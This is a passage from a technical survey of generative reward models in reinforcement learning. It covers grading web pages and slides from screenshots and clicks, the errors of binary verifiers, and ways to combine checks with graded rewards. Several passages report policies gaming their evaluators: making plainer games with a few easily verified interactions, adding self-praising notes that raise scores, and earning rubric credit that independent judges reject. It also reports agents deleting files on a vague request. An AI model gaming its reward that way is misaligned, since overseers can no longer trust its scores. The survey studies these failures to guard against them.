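| RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5 | 24.8% | 82.5 |

Average risk combines four benchmarks of unsafe behavior, so lower is better. RUBAS clearly helped the smaller model, but it had only a slight lead on the larger one. Both binary rewards left a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, unable to use tools properly, whereas RUBAS reduced its risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved its tool use.

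The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of grading, because RUBAS also checks things that the binary rewards ignore. An experiment that removed one area of criteria at a time shows how much the choice of criteria matters. Removing the criteria for the final response lowered the smaller model's safety score by 12 points. Removing those for tool inputs raised its safety score by 6.2 points but lowered its tool-use score by 3.8. An agent that makes more mistakes with its tools may be less able to carry out a harmful request, so a higher safety score doesn't always mean better judgment.

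In one test case, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the comparison models started deleting, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation. A binary rule that rewards any safe tool call wouldn't give that question a higher reward, even though asking could have saved the shop's orders. However, 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful requests and only 118 were ordinary, and a language model invented the scenarios. Loye and colleagues recommend testing with live tools and real users, and keeping human confirmation for high-impact actions.

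## Grading the appearance and function of artifacts

A web page with tidy code can still look terrible, and a GRM that reads only the code may not detect this. *Kimi K2.5* describes its GRMs as working across text and images "without modality barriers", but doesn't explain how they inspect an artifact. Other teams have published their procedures, which are similar enough that one web page can serve as an example for them.

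### From code to a grade

Suppose a user asks for a one-page website for a bicycle repair shop, with opening hours, prices and a booking form. The policy writes the code, and the evaluator first tries to run it. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2025) installs the site's dependencies and starts the site. If that fails, the policy gets the error message and another attempt. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a reward of zero when the page doesn't produce valid screenshots. Without this rule, code that reads well but never renders could still earn a good mark.

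An automated browser then takes a screenshot of the page. A vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text, receives the screenshot and the user's request. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) uses GPT-5 to score how well the style fits the request, how well the page uses visual elements, and whether the layout is coherent.

A screenshot of the booking form doesn't show whether the form works, so another agent clicks through the page. In Xiao and colleagues' system, GPT-4o lists the interactions that matter most for the request, tries several, and compares screenshots from before and after each one. Each interaction scores 1 if the page responds correctly and 0 otherwise. If the price link and the map work but the form doesn't, the page gets 2 points. The reward is a weighted sum of this score, the screenshot score and a basic check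 of the code.

Here is how the work might divide between code and a GRM for the repair shop:

| Quality | What code can detect | What the GRM has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Overlapping or cut-off text | Whether a visitor quickly finds the booking form |
| Legibility | Small type, low contrast | Whether a busy photo makes the prices hard to read |
| Consistency | The number of fonts and colors | Whether the parts look like one design |
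| Function | Broken links, script errors | Whether a booking ends with a clear confirmation |
| Fit to the request | Whether hours and prices appear | Whether the page suits a repair shop and not a bank |

The rules in the middle column detect faults, but a page without faults may still be poorly designed. For example, a page with plain black text on a white background and a working form would pass every rule.

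Teams disagree about whether the GRM should also read the code. The benchmark *ArtifactsBench* (2025) gives its judge the code and a ten-item checklist, half of it about qualities such as robustness that screenshots can't show. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to make teaching materials, gives its visual judges only the rendered image and a record of automated tests. Withholding the code seems safer for training, because a code comment describing a "smooth, accessible booking form" can't influence the judge's score.

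### What the screenshots leave out

Li and colleagues take three screenshots, one when the page has loaded and two more at one-second intervals. The GRM can detect movement between screenshots, but a flicker lasting a tenth of a second will probably fall between two of them. It also can't grade a state that nobody triggered, such as the error message after a mistyped phone number. WebGen-Agent bases its appearance score on the landing page alone.

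The clicking agent also makes mistakes, and if it misunderstands a button, the page loses the point. A page that confuses the agent may be badly designed, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but agents also have trouble with things that people find easy.

Games are harder to evaluate because a few clicks reveal little about them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that can hold down keys, press them in combination and wait. One judge scores each action, and another gives the whole session a score $R$ from 0 to 100. Even with this evidence, the judges tended to overlook a decline in appearance when function improved. The policy could raise its reward by making plainer games with fewer features and a few easily verified interactions.

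To prevent this, the researchers had a capable model make a reference page for each request before training. A judge compares the best screenshot of the policy's page with the best one of the reference and estimates how much worse it looks, from 0 to 100. With this penalty $D$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{R - D}{100}$$

A game with a mark of 80 and a penalty of 15 gets 0.65. A page that looks better than the reference gets no bonus, so the comparison only discourages pages that look worse.

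VLMs are also poor at judging exact proportions. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu et al., 2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether slides had the standard 16:9 aspect ratio. The model accepted nearly all of them, including some that were almost square.

### Training on screenshots and clicks

In the web-page experiments below, reinforcement learning with visual feedback improved every listed score. "Before" means after any supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

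| Experiment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 7B model | Website functions | 38.9% | 45.4% |
| | Appearance | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 4B model | Design, from screenshots | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| | Successful interactions per page | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Li and colleagues (ReLook), 7B model | *ArtifactsBench*, 300 tasks | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 35B model | Browser games | 68.8 | 75.3 |
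| | Website functions | 48.8% | 56.9% |

Xiao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that it matters whether the judge sees the page. When they trained the same policy with a judge that scored only the HTML, the code that defines the page, the policy reached 79.0 for design and 0.71 for interactions, so most of the improvement required a judge that ran the page. The size of the gain is less certain because the agents that supplied the training reward also scored the test.

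Lu and colleagues' agent revises its site in steps, and each step earns the sum of its screenshot score and its click-through score. Accuracy reached 45.4% with both scores and about 40% with only one. It reached 42.5% when the whole trajectory received a single advantage based on its best step, so scoring every step also helped, probably because the agent's later edits sometimes damage a good page.

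ReLook is stricter about bad revisions. During training, the policy can get feedback from a VLM and revise its page, but the system keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the best one so far. This rule added two points on the *ArtifactsBench* tasks. However, the policy gets up to ten tries and the system never rescores an accepted revision, so if the VLM's scores are noisy, some accepted revisions will have scored higher only by chance.

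Li and colleagues tested with a different VLM from the one used in training, and also asked five people to run pages for 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained policy did better on 50 tasks, worse on 20 and about the same on 30. The policy scored 27.9 with help from the VLM at test time and 25.4 without it, but removing that help cut the time per request from 123 seconds to 18.

A better appearance didn't guarantee better function. On a set of web tasks with unit tests, a simpler version of the training that rewarded only the VLM's score lowered the 7B model's pass rate from 65.0% to 63.3%, although it raised another model's. The full method raised the 7B model's pass rate to 67.5%.

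Wang and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 requests, mostly for games, yet the policy also improved on ordinary websites. When a click or key press worked, the browser recorded which functions had run, and training gave the tokens in those functions more credit for the reward than other tokens. This made the artifacts' functionality improve faster.

### Slides and posters

Rules work best for slides, which have a fixed shape and many faults that are geometric. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a slide reward that first applies rules to the code, such as those for spacing and color. It then measures the elements of the rendered slide and checks the image for odd patterns of white space. The share of slides in the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. In 67.5% of comparisons, people preferred the new model's slides to those of the older GLM-4.5,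 though the two models differ in much more than this reward.

Pan and colleagues, some of them also at Zhipu AI, tested rules directly against GRMs. Their rules measure a slide's shape, empty space, collisions between elements and visual balance. For balance, a program finds the center of visual weight $(x, y)$ and its distance from the slide's center $(x_c, y_c)$, as fractions of the width and height:

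$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{x - x_c}{0.05}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y - y_c}{0.15}\right)^2}$$

A 5% shift to the side counts as much as a 15% shift up or down, because people notice sideways imbalance more. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) targets the same four faults, plus poor font readability.

The researchers trained the same policy with different rewards and asked people with experience in slide design to rate the results:

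| Reward | Slides within 5% of 16:9 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36% | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the code | 64% | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini, viewing the slide | 45% | 3.35 |
| Rules | 85% | 3.56 |

The GRM that viewed the slides barely improved them. It gave all eight slides the same score in about 30% of groups, compared with 0.14% for the rules. *CogEvol* adds random amounts of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that such ties don't leave the update empty, but these amounts contain no information about which slide is better.

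In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make slides, posters and dashboards, and their work weakens the otherwise strong argument these results provide against visual GRMs. For each request, an image generator draws an example of a good design. The image may contain wrong text or numbers, so the policy takes the content from the request and uses the image only as a guide to style. A "design graph" lists the elements the artifact should have and how they relate. A VLM answers yes/no questions derived from this graph, which might include whether the sales chart is directly under its heading. The reward is the share of questions that the artifact passes.

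| Visual reward, in addition to checks for correct content and code | Visual quality |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6 |
| Rules for layout and white space | 68.1 |
| Those rules and one overall VLM score | 68.9 |
| Those rules and yes/no questions written without the graph | 72.6 |
| Those rules and yes/no questions from the graph | 75.8 |

Adding one overall score to the rules improved results by less than a point, which fits Pan and colleagues' result. Adding the specific questions improved them by almost eight. The yes/no format can't fully explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues' VLM detected faults no better when it gave binary answers. Checking a named chart's position is much easier than deciding whether a slide is "unbalanced". The comparison somewhat favors the questions, since the test also uses a VLM with a yes/no checklist. But people agreed with the VLM's answers on 89.3%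 of the training questions they checked, and they rated the larger AesCode model's designs about as attractive as GPT-5.5's.

Scoring slides one at a time can miss faults in the deck as a whole. In *Learning to Present* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 grades each slide's code and screenshot for qualities such as color harmony and spacing, and the aesthetic reward averages the grades. A deck that switches from blue to orange halfway through could still get a high aesthetic reward.

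### Illustrated reports

A chart in a report can look good but be inaccurate. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 as a GRM to grade research reports that mix text with charts and photographs. Code measures the sharpness and contrast of the images. The GRM assesses whether charts are readable, captions explain the figures, and each figure adds something to the surrounding text. It also compares charts with their cited sources.

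Reports from Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch scored 80.4 out of 100 for figure quality but only 5.8 for agreement between charts and sources. Perplexity Deep Research scored 73.6 and 8.4. Ma and colleagues' own agent, which saves the source of each chart's data, scored between 77 and 79 for agreement, depending on the underlying model. These are benchmark scores, not training rewards, but they suggest that a policy trained with a GRM that sees only the finished page might learn to add attractive charts that nobody has checked.

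### Agreement with human taste

GRMs closely reproduce human rankings of models. *ArtifactsBench* reports 94.4% consistency with the ranking on WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between web pages. Xiao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between their benchmark's ranking of ten models and the votes on a similar site, Design Arena, where 1 would mean the same order.

Those rankings average over hundreds of pages. In training, a GRM grades individual artifacts, and on those, judges' agreement with people is mixed. The judge in *ArtifactsBench* agreed with experts on up to 91% of pairs, and Gao and colleagues' visual score matched people's choices in 81% of pairs, with more agreement when the scores were further apart. On Pan and colleagues' slides, however, GPT-5.2's overall scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.22 with human ratings. About 70% of the differences between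 the human raters' scores were within one point, so differences in taste can't explain the low correlation.

Graders agree more easily on whether an artifact works than on how it looks. *GLM-5* describes an agent that tests web pages against a checklist. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 items, and most of the disagreements were about visual quality.

People also disagree with one another. When ten people compared 200 pairs of web pages for Xiao and colleagues, two people agreed 68.7% of the time, while the GPT judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it follows the majority taste. Ignoring ties, suppose each person independently sides with the majority 81% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 69% of cases, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with each person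 81% of the time. The measured figures are what we would expect from a judge that has learned the majority taste almost perfectly.

### Whether designs become alike

As with chat answers, rewarding average taste can train a policy to ignore minority preferences, and the criteria can narrow the range of designs further. Xiao and colleagues' judge rewards "modern design features such as lighting, transparency, and gradients", which may suit a music app but not a funeral home's website. The grader in *Learning to Present* gives higher scores to slides that look ready for executives.

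Pan and colleagues come closest to measuring lost variety. They normally penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89 out of 4, but entropy fell from 0.099 to 0.072, and the policy dropped most of its designs and kept a few safe templates. With the penalty, entropy stayed slightly above its original level of 0.095. The reward in this experiment came entirely from rules, so designs can become alike even without a GRM. Entropy is also an indirect measure, since it reflects variety in the code rather than in how the slides look.

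Some uniformity is welcome, because overlapping text is a flaw in any design. Where designs can reasonably differ, Pan and colleagues suggest adapting the reward to different cultures and groups of users. Gao and colleagues give each request its own reference image and questions, so a poster for a jazz festival needn't follow the same design as a sales dashboard. But the references used in reinforcement learning all came from one image generator, GPT-Image-2. After training, the smaller AesCode model lost only one point of visual quality when it worked without a reference, compared with ten for GPT-5.5. It had evidently learned much from the images, possibly including the generator's usual style.

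## Combining graded scores with binary verifiers

Many requests have one part that code can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and another that needs judgment, such as whether the explanation is clear. The K2.5 paper describes its GRMs as working on top of verified rewards. Verified rewards and GRM grades can be combined in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the check and the grade disagree.

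### What checks get right and wrong

Binary verifiers take little compute and need no human annotation, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, count among the main reasons for their appeal. A verifier written in code also gives the same verdict each time it checks the same output, while a GRM's sampled grades can vary. A binary verdict depends on a fact, such as whether a program converts the string "1,200" to the number 1200, so a warm tone or tidy layout can't raise the reward.

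Most of Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies is about how these verifiers fail. When checks on mathematical answers make mistakes, they mainly reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four widely used verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of one library, 93% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation, so a correct rollout could receive no reward because of a period after the number. Policies don't produce all of these variants equally often, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in training. But Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a verifier were correct. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such errors to differences in language, formatting and notation.

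Code can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four verifiers tolerates a difference of 0.01%, so it passes 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upward and none below.

Using a model as the verifier can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The MATH-500 figures below come from Gupta and Joshi. The others come from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which used 250 problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule.

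| Problems | Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Code | 10.4% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Hard to compare | Code, strictest version | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Hard to compare | Code, best version | 31.6% | 0% |
| Hard to compare | Scalar reward model with a low cutoff | 8.3% | 46.4% |

Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but accept behavior that only looks right. In a case from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the test for a curve-fitting function covered only data with missing values in both variables, and an incorrect patch passed.

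How often wrong patches pass depends heavily on the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench tasks and found 23 tasks in the Lite version whose original tests were too weak. Of 599 patches that had passed those tests, 170 were wrong. The share was lower across a whole benchmark in a study cited by *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which tested three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect on average. Contest problems often have tests designed to catch wrong solutions. On tasks built from such problems, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only 4 wrong patches among 216 that had passed but differed from the reference.

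Training can tolerate many of these errors if they are random. If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

For the two MATH-500 verifiers in the table, $J$ is about 0.90 for code and 0.50 for the language model. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy should still learn in the right direction, only more slowly. But real errors usually follow a pattern, and a policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than the error rate.

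### Weighted sums

Let $v$ be 1 if a rollout passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $g$ be the GRM's grade between 0 and 1. The simplest combination gives each a weight and adds them:

$$R = w_v\, v + w_g\, g$$

Suppose one rollout gives the correct answer in a few plain words and gets a grade of 0.3. Another gives a wrong answer with a polished explanation and gets 0.9. If the binary check and the grade each have a weight of 0.5, the correct answer gets the higher reward, 0.65 to 0.45. If the check has a weight of 0.1 and the grade 0.9, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, 0.81 to 0.37, and training makes it more likely.

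In general, the wrong answer wins when

$$w_g\,(g_{\text{wrong}} - g_{\text{correct}}) > w_v$$

The grades here differ by 0.6, so if the weights add up to 1, the wrong answer scores higher whenever the check's weight is below 0.375. Grades can't differ by more than 1, so correct answers always score higher when the check has more than half the weight, provided its verdicts are right. The combined reward used with SWE-RM has the same property.

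*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the check much less weight. It describes models that predict what an environment will return after an agent's action, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the team multiplies the mean score $m$ by five. For a subset of the data, code also runs a pass/fail check, and a pass counts as 25 points. The team combines rubric and check at 9:1. If these are the weights in a sum, the reward is

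$$R = 0.9 \times 5m + 0.1 \times 25v$$

Passing the check adds 2.5 points to the reward. One extra rubric point, for example for factuality, raises the mean by 0.2 and the reward by 0.9, so three extra rubric points add more to the reward than passing the check does.

That 9:1 ratio would be risky for mathematics, but it is easier to defend here because the code checks only particular parts of a prediction, and a good prediction needn't match details such as timestamps. The Qwen Team regards the code check as a safeguard against reward hacking. It reports that training converged stably with the combined reward but slowly with a purely binary one, for which a judge decided whether the policy's prediction or the initial model's was closer to the real output. This result supports using a graded reward for the task, but it doesn't show whether 9:1 works better than an even split.

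### Gates

A gate counts the grade only if the rollout passes the check:

$$R = v\,(w_v + w_g\, g)$$

Even with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the plain correct answer now gets 0.37 and the polished wrong one gets 0. Without the term $w_v$, a correct answer with a grade of 0 would get no more reward than a wrong one.

A gate is only as reliable as its check. If the polished answer is 10,001 instead of 10,000 and the verifier's tolerance accepts it, it earns 0.91, more than the correct answer. A weighted sum gives the same result in this case. But a gate does more harm than a sum when the check rejects a correct answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) simulates verifiers that reject correct answers in a particular format. With such a verifier and equal weights, a rejected correct answer with a grade of 0.9 would earn 0.45 under a sum and nothing under a gate. A gate also gives the policy no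 signal when every rollout in a group fails the check, however much their grades differ.

The case for gates is that weights often don't control what a policy learns. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the policy favored it over correctness. Halving its weight barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Both rewards came from code, but a GRM's grade may cause the same problem if a polished style is easier to learn than correct reasoning.

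### Checking some criteria with code

A response can contain some facts that code can check and others that need judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and chose an evaluation method separately for each rubric criterion.

Suppose a criterion requires the response to state that a clock shows 3:40. The GRM extracts the time from the response, and code compares it with the target. The GRM isn't given the target or the image, so it can't fill in a correct time that the response never stated. For criteria that code can't check, the GRM assigns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 itself, using a written reference but not the image.

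The rubric labels each criterion $k$ as essential or additional and gives it a weight $w_k$. If $s_k$ is its score, rescaled within the group of rollouts to spread out close results, the reward is

$$R = m \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. An answer that misreads the clock therefore can't make up for it with extra detail. A second gate sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

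Yu and colleagues trained the GRM before using it. They had several stronger models score sample responses and kept the median score for each criterion. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the GRM for valid output and for matching the extracted values and median scores. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, though ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 94.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the stronger models, so a mistake that most of them share would count as correct.

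The code check made little difference on normal responses, where the GRM was 95.3% accurate without it. It helped more on responses that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. When a response reasoned about the question but gave no final answer, the GRM wrongly gave credit 15.1% of the time without the code check and 11.5% with it. For plausible wrong answers, the check reduced the rate from 7.1% to 5.6%.

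Training with this reward beat training on final-answer checks with all three datasets that Yu and colleagues tried:

| Training data | Final-answer check | Robust rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 73.5. For both methods, the reported checkpoint is the one that did best on those same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the rubrics and the rescaling changed too.

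### Vetoes for serious faults

A gate lets through any answer that passes the check, even if the reasoning includes an invented fact. A veto removes the reward for a serious fault whether or not the answer is correct:

$$R = (1 - f)\,(w_v\, v + w_g\, g)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the evaluator finds such a fault and 0 otherwise. When $f = 0$, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so the veto doesn't stop a polished wrong answer from scoring highest unless its error counts as serious.

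In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a veto to train a model that answers questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Gemini-3-Pro wrote an average of seven criteria for each question, including "pitfalls" such as a likely misreading of the image. A judge model compared the final answer with a reference and marked each criterion as met or not. The answer and the criteria each counted for half the reward, but a confirmed pitfall canceled both.

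A veto makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If Gemini misread a chart when it wrote a pitfall, a response that reads the chart correctly could lose its entire score, and the judge couldn't detect the error because it doesn't receive the image. Tian and colleagues limit one source of error by ignoring pitfall judgments that fail for technical reasons.

Across four benchmark scores for general and academic questions, training on answers alone averaged 66.3, and adding the rubric to the reward raised the average to 67.7. Across seven scores for visual mathematics, charts and logic, training on answers alone averaged 61.9, and the researchers' final method averaged 62.5. These gains are modest, and differences in batch size may account for some of them. No run kept the rubric but dropped the veto, so the results don't show whether canceling the whole reward helps.

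### Grading within the passing and failing groups

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses grades to separate rollouts with the same verdict without letting a failure overtake a pass. It first divides the rollouts for a prompt into those that passed and those that failed. Within each group, $u$ is a rollout's position between the lowest grade (0) and the highest (1). The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rollout passed} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

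Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for others. Suppose two passing rollouts have grades of 0.3 and 0.7, and two failing ones have 0.5 and 0.9. With both set to 0.05, the passing rollouts get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05 and the failing ones get −0.05 and 0.05, so the failing rollout graded 0.9 still gets a lower reward than either passing one.

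Unlike a gate, this method also gives the policy something to learn from when every rollout fails. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify the small score differences between those failed rollouts, including any noise.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were easy to check. The grades came from AceMath-7B-RM, a scalar reward model, so the experiment tests the method of combining rewards but does not test a generative reward model.

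| Reward | Easy to check (average of four tests) | Hard to check (one test) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums did about as well as the check alone, or worse. Scale may be part of the reason. AceMath's scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, and in another run their average rose above 30. If the sums used the raw scores, a score gap of just over one point would outweigh the check at equal weights.

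Most of HERO's gain seems to come from grading the failures. When only failing rollouts received graded rewards, the policy still scored 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on the hard one. This is an argument against strict gates, which ignore the grade when a rollout fails. Some failing rollouts may also be correct answers in an unexpected form, which a good reward model can rank at the top of their group.

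The result on the hard test may not carry over to other models. With OctoThinker-8B as the base model, HERO scored 28.4 on that test and the check alone scored 31.6. HERO still averaged higher across both hard tests, 32.6 to 30.3.

### Normalizing each reward separately

An algorithm that adds the rewards and then divides by the group's standard deviation can assign the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two binary rewards. If one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. These advantages don't change if the first rollout earns only one reward.

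GDPO, their alternative to GRPO, normalizes each reward before adding them. For a check and a grade, rollout $j$ gets

$$A_j = w_v\,\frac{v_j - \bar v}{\sigma_v} + w_g\,\frac{g_j - \bar g}{\sigma_g}$$

where the bars mark group means and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward. The algorithm then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In the example, the rollout that earns both rewards now gets 1.41 before this last step, and a rollout that earns only one still gets 0.71.

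Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, with one reward for the right tool calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of outputs correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. These rewards were computed by code, but other researchers have since used GDPO with grades from models. *APE* (2026) uses scores from a vision-language model to train a model that improves prompts for image generators. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent with several rewards.

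Separate normalization has a drawback when one reward should take priority. It puts the check and the grade on the same scale, however small the original differences in grades were. With the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one as the only two rollouts, equal weights make the two parts cancel exactly, although an ordinary sum favored the correct answer. In a larger group, the wrong answer wins when

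$$w_g\,\frac{g_{\text{wrong}} - g_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma_g} > \frac{w_v}{\sigma_v}$$

If half the rollouts pass, $\sigma_v$ is 0.5. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier group of eight, a wrong answer needs a grade only 0.24 higher than a correct answer's to outrank it at equal weights.

Gating the grade before normalizing it avoids this. A rollout that fails the check then has a grade of 0, so it can't score above a passing rollout on either reward, and no positive weights can rank it higher overall. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods in their mathematics experiment, again giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

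## Reward hacking and bias in graded evaluators

Gates and vetoes decide how much a GRM's grade counts when a check disagrees with it, but they don't correct errors in the grade itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an evaluator's score for an output $y$ as a sum:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

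Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $\epsilon$ is random error, and $B$ is bias, meaning anything about the output that raises its score without making it better. Random error mostly averages out over thousands of rollouts, but bias doesn't, because the same feature raises the score every time.

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers open with a summary, and the GRM scores those answers 0.1 too high. In a test on ordinary answers, this raises the average score by 0.002, which is too little to notice. In training, answers with a summary tend to score higher than the others in their group, so the policy writes more of them, until nearly every score is 0.1 too high. By then the policy's answers are quite different from those the developer used to test the GRM, and the measured error rate may no longer apply.

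### Three faults

A GRM's grade can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies. The deposit email can illustrate them all:

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The GRM misapplies a criterion | A criterion requires the amount and a deadline, and an email with only the amount gets full credit | A better evaluator with the same rubric |
| The rubric omits something important | No criterion covers accuracy, so an email that cites an invented lease clause loses nothing | A judgment made without the rubric |
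| The policy writes for the evaluator | The email ends with a note on how polite and complete it is, and the score goes up | A comparison of outputs from early and late in training |

A better GRM should make fewer mistakes with the deadline and be less influenced by the note. It still wouldn't catch the invented clause, because even a perfect application of the incomplete rubric would miss it.

### Credit that independent judges reject

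Mahmoud and colleagues designed their May 2026 study to separate a GRM's mistakes from a rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained the model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak evaluator and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

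Before training, the researchers compared several possible evaluators with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers. The figures are shares of all verdicts:

| Evaluator | Medicine: wrongly gave credit | Medicine: wrongly withheld it | Science: wrongly gave credit | Science: wrongly withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
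| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four tend to score too high, which is more dangerous than scoring too low because training pushes a policy toward responses that get undeserved credit, not toward those that get undeserved penalties.

To see how training affected these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy on 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training evaluator had begun to credit since the last check. Their *exploitation rate* is the rubric-weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members reject.

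With GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains came from credit that no panel member would have given. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger evaluator therefore greatly reduced exploitation, but it still gave some false credit throughout. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points.

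Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because when a policy runs out of real improvements, false credit makes up a larger share of any new credit even if its amount stays the same. But other measurements show that quality did fall. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the weak evaluator, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's reward climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On a sample of HealthBench questions, the policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It still finished better than it started, but more than half of the run brought no further improvement. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6%.

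The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, the evaluator treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or left out the supporting explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

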